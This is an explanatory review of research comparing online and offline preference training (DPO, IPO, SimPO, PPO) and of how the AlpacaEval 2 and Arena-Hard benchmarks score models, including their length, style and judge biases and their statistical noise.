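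Online training still did better. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online policies generally won more comparisons against a fixed baseline, with the gold model as judge. Their best win rates were also higher on all four data sets, especially for summaries and helpfulness. Under both online and offline training, win rates rose and then fell as the policies over-optimised. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports the same problem for DPO, IPO and SLiC, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

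#### Coverage and timing

Online training might outperform offline training because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run of 4,000 updates with 32 pairs each, or 128,000 pairs. Training a new policy on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, because the starting weights, data and loss were the same. They then shuffled the pairs and trained again.

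Training on the shuffled data gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. The shuffled run used the same responses, labels and loss as the online run, so the difference between them must come from the order of the data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the good results of semi-online DPO.

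A likely reason is that comparisons are most useful when they are between responses the policy might currently write. Early in training, the policy would rarely write the responses its later version does, so learning to rank two of those responses changes its usual output very little. Late in training, a pair of responses from the start of training may correct a mistake the policy no longer makes.

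#### Better responses in the data

Better responses in the training data didn't help much either. Tang and colleagues generated pairs of responses with the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labeled them with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the SFT model. This is surprising if one thinks of offline training as imitating good answers. It also contradicts the theory behind IPO, which predicts a policy better than the one that generated the data. That prediction assumes the data could contain any possible response, but a strong policy generates only a narrow range of them.

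Pairs worked much better when one response came from the SFT model and the other from an online policy after 800 updates. Pairs from policies after 800 and 4,000 updates did poorly, despite a similar contrast between the responses. Offline training therefore seems to need at least one response in each pair to be close to what the starting model would write. The original data sets, which were hard to beat, met this condition because the SFT model had trained on their responses.

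#### Ranking and writing

DPO and IPO train a policy to rank responses, but the evidence doesn't support the explanation that offline training fails because the policy ranks them badly. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly and online ones slightly under 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

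The chosen responses also became less probable in every type of run, with the largest drop offline. This is the likelihood displacement described earlier. An online policy would soon stop sampling responses that had become unlikely, so its next preference pairs would contain the responses that had become more likely.

#### A different loss and larger models

To test whether this kind of loss was the cause, Tang and colleagues replaced it with one that only raises the probability of the winning response. Online training still did better, again except on Chatbot Arena. But with the new loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run. The order of the data seems to matter mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of the rejected response.

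Increasing the policy's size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly. On two of the three tasks, the gap between training on online data in its original order and training on the same data shuffled narrowed faster, so the order may matter less for large models. But the researchers used smaller batches and fewer updates for the larger policies, and even 11 billion parameters is modest for a current model. They report most results as curves for small T5 models, so the size of each effect is hard to state precisely.

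Whether online or offline training works better also depends on the loss in image generation. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compares the two for Stable Diffusion 1.5, using win rates against the original model on five metrics. Online DPO, which learns from the differences between preferred and rejected images, beat offline DPO on all five metrics by 3 to 19 points. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the preferred images, did better offline on all five, because the images in the data set were generally better than those the model produced during training.

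### Where the studies conflict

None of these experiments included SimPO, so they bear on it only by analogy. For DPO and IPO, they attribute the online advantage as follows:

| Study | Fresh samples | Loss | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | 63% of PPO's lead over DPO, including the effect of new labels | Up to 37% of the lead, including PPO's other differences | Not separated from fresh samples |
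| Ivison and colleagues | Part of a total lead of 0.7 points | Part of the same 0.7 points | A further 0.6 points from a 70B model |
| Tang and colleagues | Most of the gap, except on Chatbot Arena | Gap remains on most tasks with a simpler loss | Not the cause, since shuffled data had the same labels |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | 5 points on Math500, 12 on Arena-Hard | −1 point on Math500 and +4 on Arena-Hard for GRPO | The same in all chat runs |

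The 63% comes from the dialogue scores, where moving from DPO to iterative DPO closed 0.067 of the 0.107 gap.

DPO's original tests are the hardest to reconcile with these findings. DPO beat PPO on Reddit summaries, yet Tang and colleagues found one of the largest online advantages on the same kind of data. Both results can be right, because Tang and colleagues used the same loss online and offline, while Rafailov and colleagues compared two different algorithms. A poorly tuned PPO could lose more through bad optimisation than it gained from fresh samples. The sentiment test supports this, since PPO did worse than DPO even with a perfect reward. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because even basic PPO scored 0.706 in Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, well above DPO's 0.611. The preference data in that test came from an unrelated model, which probably put DPO at a greater disadvantage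 than it had on summaries.

The evidence on problems with checkable answers also conflicts. Iterative DPO made Xu and colleagues' models worse at programming, while Lanchantin and colleagues found that semi-online and online DPO improved maths scores as much as GRPO did. Code may be harder, but the preference pairs also differed. Lanchantin and colleagues used only the model's own responses and skipped prompts it could not solve, whereas Xu and colleagues used solutions from elsewhere for those prompts. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, the chosen responses also did not lose much probability, so displacement was not a serious problem.

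Training on the model's own responses isn't always enough. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models on pairs of the models' own responses, the models refused unsafe requests less often, even though both responses in most pairs were refusals. Pairing the best and worst of several responses, or a correct answer with an incorrect one, makes this failure less likely.

The studies disagree most about the size of the online advantage. Ivison and colleagues found an advantage of 0.7 points, while Lanchantin and colleagues found 30 points on AlpacaEval 2. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Ivison and colleagues averaged over abilities such as factual knowledge, which preference training hardly changes, and on AlpacaEval 2 alone their PPO models led by 3.4 points. They also trained their reward models on the same pairs as DPO, so PPO had no new information about preferences.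 Lanchantin and colleagues used a strong reward model trained on other data, and during online training it kept scoring the policy's new responses as they changed. Some of the 30 points may also reflect preferences that the reward model shares with the benchmark's judge, such as for certain styles, which would raise the score without making the answers more useful.

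## How AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard score a model, and how far the scores can be trusted

Both benchmarks give a model a fixed set of prompts and compare each response with one that a GPT-4 model wrote earlier. The original judge in both is gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the model wins, so a score of 30 means the judge picks its response about three times in ten. The score doesn't measure which response people would pick. Both benchmarks' developers tested that separately on existing chatbots.

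### The AlpacaEval 2 procedure

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes them as relatively simple and representative of what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline responses and also judges other models' responses against them.

For each instruction, the judge receives the two responses in random order. According to Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the project's documentation, version 2 uses the log-probabilities of the judge's answer, not just its choice. If the judge gives the model's response an 80% chance of being better, that instruction counts as 0.8 of a win. The raw win rate is the average of the 805 values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of 805. Identical responses count as half a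 win, so the baseline scores 50%. A full evaluation costs less than $10.

The raw win rate is easy to inflate. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary responses rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

### Removing the effect of length

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge picks the model's response is

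$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) \;+\; (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the responses and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra sentence matters less than the one before. The third term allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. The length-controlled win rate leaves out the second term and averages the rest over all instructions:

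$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

Suppose a model is slightly worse than the baseline, with $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.4$, its length coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1, and the instruction term is zero. If its response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, and the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.36)$, or 59%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model is favored only because its response is longer.

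Length control also changed scores on the real leaderboard. Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model, which picked the best of 16 responses, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, with responses 28% longer than the baseline's. GPT-4-0613 had a raw win rate of 15.8%, with responses 44% shorter than the baseline's. After length control, the two were nearly level, with 30.0% for the Snorkel model and 30.2% for GPT-4-0613. Dubois and colleagues found that the largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses.

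Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction once, from all the models together, and then fits the other coefficients for each model separately, so a new entry doesn't change the scores of earlier ones. It also penalises large values of the length coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$, because a developer could otherwise raise a model's score by cutting its bad responses down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. In the paper's test, this trick raised a score from 3.7 to 25.9 without the penalty and to 12.2 with it.

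Length control reduces the effect of instructions about length, but some of it remains. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
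| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raises Claude 2.1's score by 5 points, even after the correction for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar effect for a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

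Some of the preference for longer answers may be legitimate, since a more detailed answer can be a better one. The regression doesn't separate useful detail from padding, so it removes the reward for both. It also corrects too little when a model's responses are always much longer than the baseline's. If every response is at least two standard deviations longer, the tanh term always lies between 0.96 and 1. It then acts as a constant, and its effect can't be separated from the model's general quality using the data. The penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$ causes the regression to attribute most of that effect to quality.

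### How Arena-Hard chooses and judges its prompts

Arena-Hard uses 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. To choose them, Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) started with 200,000 of the site's prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text. They then grouped the rest by meaning into about 4,000 topics.

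GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video has all seven, while the greeting "Yo, what up my brother" has none. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics whose prompts averaged below five. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. The resulting 500 prompts are mostly well-defined technical problems, a narrow sample of what people ask chatbots.

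Arena-Hard's baseline is GPT-4-0314, an earlier and weaker model than AlpacaEval 2's. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt and then gives one of five verdicts: either response is much better, either is slightly better, or they are about equal. A large loss lowers a model's score more than a small one. Judges can favour whichever response comes first, so the judge compares each pair in both orders, giving 1,000 verdicts per model. Li and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and convert each model's strength into a win rate against the baseline.

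The error bars come from bootstrapping. Each of 100 rounds resamples the existing verdicts with replacement and recomputes the scores. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805, mostly simple | 500, mostly technical |
| Baseline | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 |
| Original judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Verdict | A probability from 0 to 1 | Five grades |
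| Order of responses | Random | Both orders |
| Correction for style | Length | None by default |
| Error bars | Standard error over prompts | 95% bootstrap interval |

### Agreement with human votes

Both teams checked their benchmark against Chatbot Arena's ranking. A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. Dubois and colleagues treat this ranking as a "silver standard", because voters may respond to surface features more than to accuracy.

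Li and colleagues argue that a rank correlation is not enough, because it doesn't account for how certain each ranking is. They define separability as the percentage of model pairs whose 95% intervals don't overlap. To measure agreement, they score a pair 1 if the benchmark and the human votes both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if the orders differ, and 0 if the benchmark can't separate them. The launch post, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), averages these scores over the pairs that human votes separate. The later paper describes an average over all pairs, but its 90.9% agreement can't have been calculated that way, because Arena-Hard separates only 87.4% of all pairs and the rest score 0.

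They also compute a Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probability that one model outranks another. Predicting the correct order with 90% confidence costs 0.01 and with 60% confidence 0.16, while 90% confidence in the wrong order costs 0.81. For 20 well-known chatbots, the results were:

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
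| Agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

MT-Bench, an older test with 80 questions, ranks the models nearly as well as the other two but can confidently separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs, so the correlation is a poor guide. Arena-Hard also predicted the full human ranking slightly better than a sample of 20,000 human votes did. In the launch post, its Brier score was 0.07, compared with 0.08 for the sample.

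Dubois and colleagues report a higher correlation for AlpacaEval 2, 0.98 across 38 models. Length control raised it from 0.94, though their bootstrap test gives a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.92 for the same benchmark is consistent with this, because they used only 20 models, from the top of the ranking, and a correlation generally falls when the items are closer together.

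The choice of prompts affects how well the judge agrees with human votes. Li and colleagues drew two random sets of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena and ran them through the same judge. In this test, which used one verdict per prompt, the random sets separated 75% and 76% of the model pairs, close to Arena-Hard's 80.5%. But their agreement with human votes was only 58% and 66%, compared with 84% for Arena-Hard. So on ordinary prompts the judge often separated models confidently but in the wrong order. One possible reason is that most chatbots can answer an easy prompt, so the verdict depends on style. AlpacaEval 2 consists largely of easy prompts, which makes its length correction more important.

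People also rank models differently depending on the prompts. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that voters rated Llama 3 8B Instruct about equal to GPT-4-0314 on English prompts in general, but well below it on hard ones. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B Instruct scores 20.6 and GPT-4-0314 scores 50. That gap is consistent with the votes on hard prompts, but it is a poor guide to how the two models compare in everyday use.

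The human ranking also changes over time. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* attributes changes in ratings to shifts in user preferences and a redesign of the site. Critics had reported a 112% gain on Arena-Hard from training on Chatbot Arena data. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Arena-Hard uses no human labels and is "not representative of Chatbot Arena". That objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who cites a higher Arena-Hard score as evidence that people would like a model more.

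### Length, formatting and the judge's own family

The AlpacaEval team collected four human judgements on each of about 650 pairs of responses. The GPT-4 judge from the benchmark's first version matched the human majority 69.2% of the time, and a single person matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. Picking the longer response matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as a person did. This result reflects the crowd workers as much as the models, and the documentation warns that these workers often favour style over factual accuracy.

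Human and machine judges had similar preferences for length on that data. Humans chose the clearly longer response 64% of the time, and machines 68%. Dubois and colleagues point out that this bias became a problem later, when developers used the leaderboard as a target and their models exploited it in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

Arena-Hard has the same weakness, as well as one for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues added an optional correction called style control, which puts style into the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B come from models with strengths $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the probability that A wins is

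$$\sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}.$$

The features $f_k$ are the length in tokens and the density of headings, bold text and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. In AlpacaEval 2's formula, both pairs differ by 20. The weights $w_k$ are the same for every model, whereas AlpacaEval 2 fits a separate length coefficient for each.

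To test the correction, Li and colleagues gave models various instructions about style:

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B, plain score | Llama 3.1 70B, style-controlled | Gemini 1.5 Flash, plain score | Gemini 1.5 Flash, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 | 68.2 | 61.5 |
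| Use as much Markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| Never use Markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |

Asking Llama for detail raised its plain score by 9 points but didn't raise its style-controlled score. None of the instructions raised a model's controlled score above its default, and Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game style-controlled scores by changing length or Markdown. The controlled scores still depend on style, though. Banning Markdown lowered Gemini's by 13 points, and asking for more Markdown lowered Llama's by 7. Prompting is also a crude way to game a benchmark, and the experiment doesn't test preference training, which changes style and content together over thousands of updates.

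The paper's headline figure of 98.6% is the agreement between the benchmark and human votes on hard prompts when style control is applied to both. Agreement was 94.4% for the plain benchmark scores.

#### Does the judge favour its relatives?

The launch post compares GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as judges of the same models on Arena-Hard:

| Model judged | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge |
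|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125 | 78.0 | 76.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 63.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 37.9 | 30.6 |
| Yi 34B Chat | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| Starling 7B Beta | 23.0 | 45.0 |

Claude models gained 11 to 17 points when Claude was the judge, which looks like favouritism, but two unrelated open models gained even more. Li and colleagues found that Claude seldom rates one response much better than another and often treats errors in code and maths as minor. This leniency pulls weak models up towards 50, but it can't explain why Sonnet and Haiku rose from below 50 to above it, or why GPT-4-0613 fell. Either Claude favours its own family or it rates GPT-4's style lower, and these scores can't show which because the baseline is a GPT-4 model.

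GPT-4 Turbo's own bias seems small by comparison. On hard prompts, it ranked OpenAI's models an average of 0.6 places higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's 0.8 places lower. Combining its verdicts with Gemini 1.5 Pro's put OpenAI's models 0.4 places too low on average and Anthropic's 0.4 too high. Dubois and colleagues found that three different judges ranked five models in the same order on AlpacaEval 2, although Mistral Large gave itself a score of 45.5% and GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. These tests all examine whether judges favour models from their own company. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns of a bias more relevant to preference training, in which judges favour models fine-tuned on their outputs.

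A model that gives the same answer to every prompt has reached a high win rate, so a high score doesn't by itself prove that the answers are good.

### Noise and the size of the gaps

The judge's randomness is small. Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard's judge three times on the same GPT-3.5 responses and got 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75. Most of the measured error comes from the limited number of prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, each score in the SimPO experiments has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors of two models are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2 points, so a gap of less than 4 points could easily be chance. Detecting a true gap of 2 points would take around 3,000 prompts. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would reduce that number, because some of the noise comes from prompts that are hard for both.

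On Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B Instruct scores 20.6, with an interval from 18.6 to 22.5. That interval may be too narrow because the two verdicts on each prompt are about the same pair of responses, so 1,000 verdicts carry less information than 1,000 separate comparisons would.

Both kinds of error bar treat the model's responses as fixed. Generating the responses again with different settings can change the score by much more than the error bars indicate. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scores 55.7 on the leaderboard in Li and colleagues' paper but 44.5 in the same paper's style experiment. The two sets of responses were different, since they averaged 628 and 606 tokens. A different system prompt or different software for running the model might account for the 11-point gap. Llama 3 70B Instruct's score also changed, from 41.1 in the launch post to 46.6 in the paper. Training a model again with another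 random seed would add further variation, which neither benchmark's error bars include.

These errors matter more when comparing training losses than when comparing chatbots, because the scores are closer together. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Instruct with nine offline losses, the resulting models scored between 16.1 and 22.6 on Arena-Hard. With an interval of 2 points either side of each score, only 11 of the 36 pairs (31%) are separable, compared with 87% of pairs among the 20 chatbots.

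Researchers still publish comparisons at this scale. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks loss functions on AlpacaEval 2 in a table without error bars. SimPO scores 0.5 points higher than DPO with one starting model and 0.4 points lower with another.

### Why ranking chatbots is easier than ranking losses

The 20 chatbots in Li and colleagues' test range from Vicuna 33B, which scores 8.6 on Arena-Hard, to GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 82.6. They differ in size, training data and age, so almost any sensible test would put most of them in the right order. Two copies of one model trained with different losses, however, have the same knowledge and nearly the same abilities, and much of the difference between them is in length, formatting and tone, which bias the judge.

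Suppose the true quality of a group of chatbots has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the judge's biases add an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 3. The benchmark's correlation with true quality is then $20/\sqrt{20^2 + 3^2} = 0.99$, and it puts about 95% of pairs in the right order. Now suppose the same judge, with the same error, compares versions of one model whose true quality has a standard deviation of only 2 points. The correlation falls to $2/\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} = 0.55$, and the benchmark orders about 69% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a benchmark with a correlation of 0.98 across chatbots can still be much less reliable at ranking versions of one model.

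The errors may also be related to the training, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judges both benchmarks. Rival methods usually train on the same pairs, so they all benefit somewhat, but the benefit is largest for the loss that exploits the labels most.

Choosing a model's best-scoring version can also inflate its score. If a developer trained ten equally good versions and kept the one with the highest AlpacaEval 2 score, luck would add about 2 points, assuming the errors were independent. Many older chatbots weren't tuned against the benchmark, so a validation that relies on them misses this effect.

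A direct test of the question would train copies of one model with different losses and have people compare the results on the benchmark's own prompts. Neither Dubois and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a test. The closest comparison in the list of 20 is between Tülu 2 DPO 70B and Llama 2 70B Chat, which share a base model but differ in both fine-tuning data and preference training. One reason for caution is that Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, which was trained with SimPO, beat a version of GPT-4 Turbo by 17 points on AlpacaEval 2 but ranked only 25th in Chatbot Arena's human votes.

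### The retired judge and Arena-Hard 2.0

Nobody can now run either benchmark in its original form through OpenAI's service. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, a user reports that OpenAI shut off the judge model, gpt-4-1106-preview, on 26 March 2026, although a later list from the company gave the date as 23 October. The baseline responses still exist as files, so a developer can use them with a different judge, but the scores would not be comparable with published ones. Switching the judge from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3 Opus moved some Arena-Hard scores by more than 20 points.

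The software around AlpacaEval has been slow to adapt. EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, a page from a general evaluation toolkit, still names the retired model as the default judge. The toolkit also doesn't support the length-controlled win rate, so its users get the raw score that Dubois and colleagues set out to replace. According to OpenTrain's *length controlled alpacaeval*, which tracks research code, the AlpacaEval repository last changed on 9 August 2025.

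Arena-Hard has had one major revision, version 2.0, released in spring 2025. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* describes 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges and support for style control. The creative-writing prompts broaden a test that had been mostly technical. OpenAI's o3-mini scores exactly 50 in Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, which suggests that it is the new baseline. It is a much stronger opponent than GPT-4-0314, so a score of 40 on version 2.0 is not comparable to the same score on version 0.1.

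The launch post promised frequent updates, but LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page shows that the data set last changed on 1 May 2025. The human leaderboards are more current, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models as recently as October 2026. Version 2.0 may also soon lose a judge, GPT-4.1, which will shut down on 14 January 2027 according to the title of a user's thread on OpenAI's forum. To compare a new model with an old one, a developer has to find or regenerate the old model's responses and have the same current judge evaluate both sets.

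## What published scores say about DPO, SimPO and their rivals

SimPO beat DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four settings that Meng and colleagues tested in 2024, by as much as 7.5 points. Of the later comparisons by other groups, one found similar leads for SimPO, two found almost none, and one that tried many settings found that the best DPO and SimPO models were about equally good.

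### The original comparison

Meng and colleagues used two model families, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in two set-ups. In the Base set-up, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat-200k, a set of example conversations, and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback's original pairs. Other groups can repeat this closely because all the data is public.

In the Instruct set-up, Meng and colleagues started from the chat models that Mistral and Meta released and used the near-on-policy pairs described earlier, which the reward model PairRM ranked. Mistral and Meta haven't disclosed how they trained these models, which may already have been through RLHF. The table follows Meng and colleagues in calling the starting model "SFT" in both set-ups. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

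| Setting | AlpacaEval 2: SFT | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's lead over DPO across four model setups ranges from 3.8 points for Llama-3-Base to 6.4 for Mistral-Base. The scores have standard errors of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so each lead is more than twice its standard error. Most of the improvement comes from doing preference training at all, since DPO achieves 51% to 76% of SimPO's gain over the starting model.

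On Arena-Hard, SimPO leads DPO by 7.5 points in Llama-3-Base and by 1.2 in Llama-3-Instruct. The 95% intervals overlap in Llama-3-Instruct (30.3 to 34.8 for DPO and 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO) but not in the other three settings.

#### Length and style

Arena-Hard has no length correction by default, and SimPO's lead there is largest where its responses are longest relative to DPO's:

| Setting | SimPO's lead on Arena-Hard | SimPO's response length relative to DPO's |
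|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 7.5 | 25% longer |
| Mistral-Base | 6.2 | 11% longer |
| Mistral-Instruct | 4.7 | 4% longer |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1.2 | 5% shorter |

Four settings are too few to prove a connection, since two unrelated sets of four numbers would fall in the same order one time in 24. But the judge is known to favour longer responses, so length probably accounts for part of the lead. Meng and colleagues report that length increased by only around 5% on Arena-Hard, which fits Mistral-Instruct but not the two Base settings.

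"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" argues that SimPO barely exploits length, citing a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 that is consistently higher than the raw one. This is true in three of the four settings, but in Mistral-Instruct the controlled rate is lower, at 32.1% compared with 34.8%.

Meng and colleagues print two answers that show the kind of difference a judge sees, both to a question about how to tell whether someone is genuinely interested in a conversation or just being polite. The Mistral-Base model trained with DPO gives a flat list of six signs, while the SimPO version groups similar signs under three headings. Meng and colleagues prefer the second answer because it is easier to follow. That is reasonable, but the answers differ more in layout than in advice.

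#### The other losses

Most of the other losses did worse than DPO. Besides SimPO, only R-DPO, which adds a length term to DPO's loss, beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. R-DPO led DPO in three of the four settings, by at most 2.3 points, and trailed SimPO by 3.6 to 4.8 points.

CPO beat SimPO once, by 22.6 to 21.0 on Arena-Hard in the Mistral-Instruct setting, though their confidence intervals overlap. Its responses there were about 50% longer than SimPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, the length correction reduced CPO's win rate in the same setting from 28.8% to 23.8%, well below SimPO's.

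The scores of some rivals are uncertain because the SimPO paper reports its results in two tables that disagree. For Llama-3-Base, the tables swap the AlpacaEval 2 scores of RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO. CPO's Arena-Hard score is 5.8 in one table and 11.6 in the other. The rows for DPO and SimPO agree to within 0.1 points, so the discrepancies don't affect the main comparison.

### How much tuning each loss received

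Meng and colleagues warn that earlier work may have underrated some methods by tuning them too little. They tried four learning rates for every loss, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, and three values of $\beta$ for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). They tested 48 hyperparameter combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO, but a wider search didn't guarantee a high score. R-DPO also had 48 combinations and SLiC-HF had 64, and both scored below SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in every setting.

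Searching more settings gives a method more chances to score well by luck. Meng and colleagues report the best result for each method and don't mention choosing it on a separate set of prompts. If all settings were equally good and their errors independent, luck would add about 2.3 points to the best of 12 scores and 3.1 to the best of 48. This 0.8-point difference is small compared with SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2, and the true figure is probably lower because every model answers the same prompts.

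More seriously, DPO's grid may have left out its best setting. Meng and colleagues found that smaller values of $\beta$ could improve AlpacaEval 2 scores for Mistral-Base, and suggested that staying close to a weak reference model doesn't help. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) sets DPO's $\beta$ to 0.01 for all four of its models, the smallest value Meng and colleagues tried. If the best value in a grid is at its edge, a value outside the grid may be better. SimPO's original grid was also too narrow. Its largest $\beta$ was 2.5, but Meng and colleagues later used 10 for Llama-3-Instruct.

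For Llama-3-Base, they tried five sampling temperatures with the DPO model and used the best one for every method, which favoured DPO.

### The effect of better labels

Meng and colleagues later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, in place of PairRM:

| Labels | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
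| – | Starting model | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| PairRM | DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| PairRM | SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 |
| ArmoRM | DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| ArmoRM | SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |

Replacing PairRM's labels with ArmoRM's raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 9.0. Switching from DPO to SimPO with PairRM's labels added only 4.4 points, so DPO with ArmoRM's labels outscored SimPO with PairRM's. A developer with a fixed budget would have gained more from a better reward model than from a better loss, which agrees with what Ivison and colleagues found for DPO and PPO.

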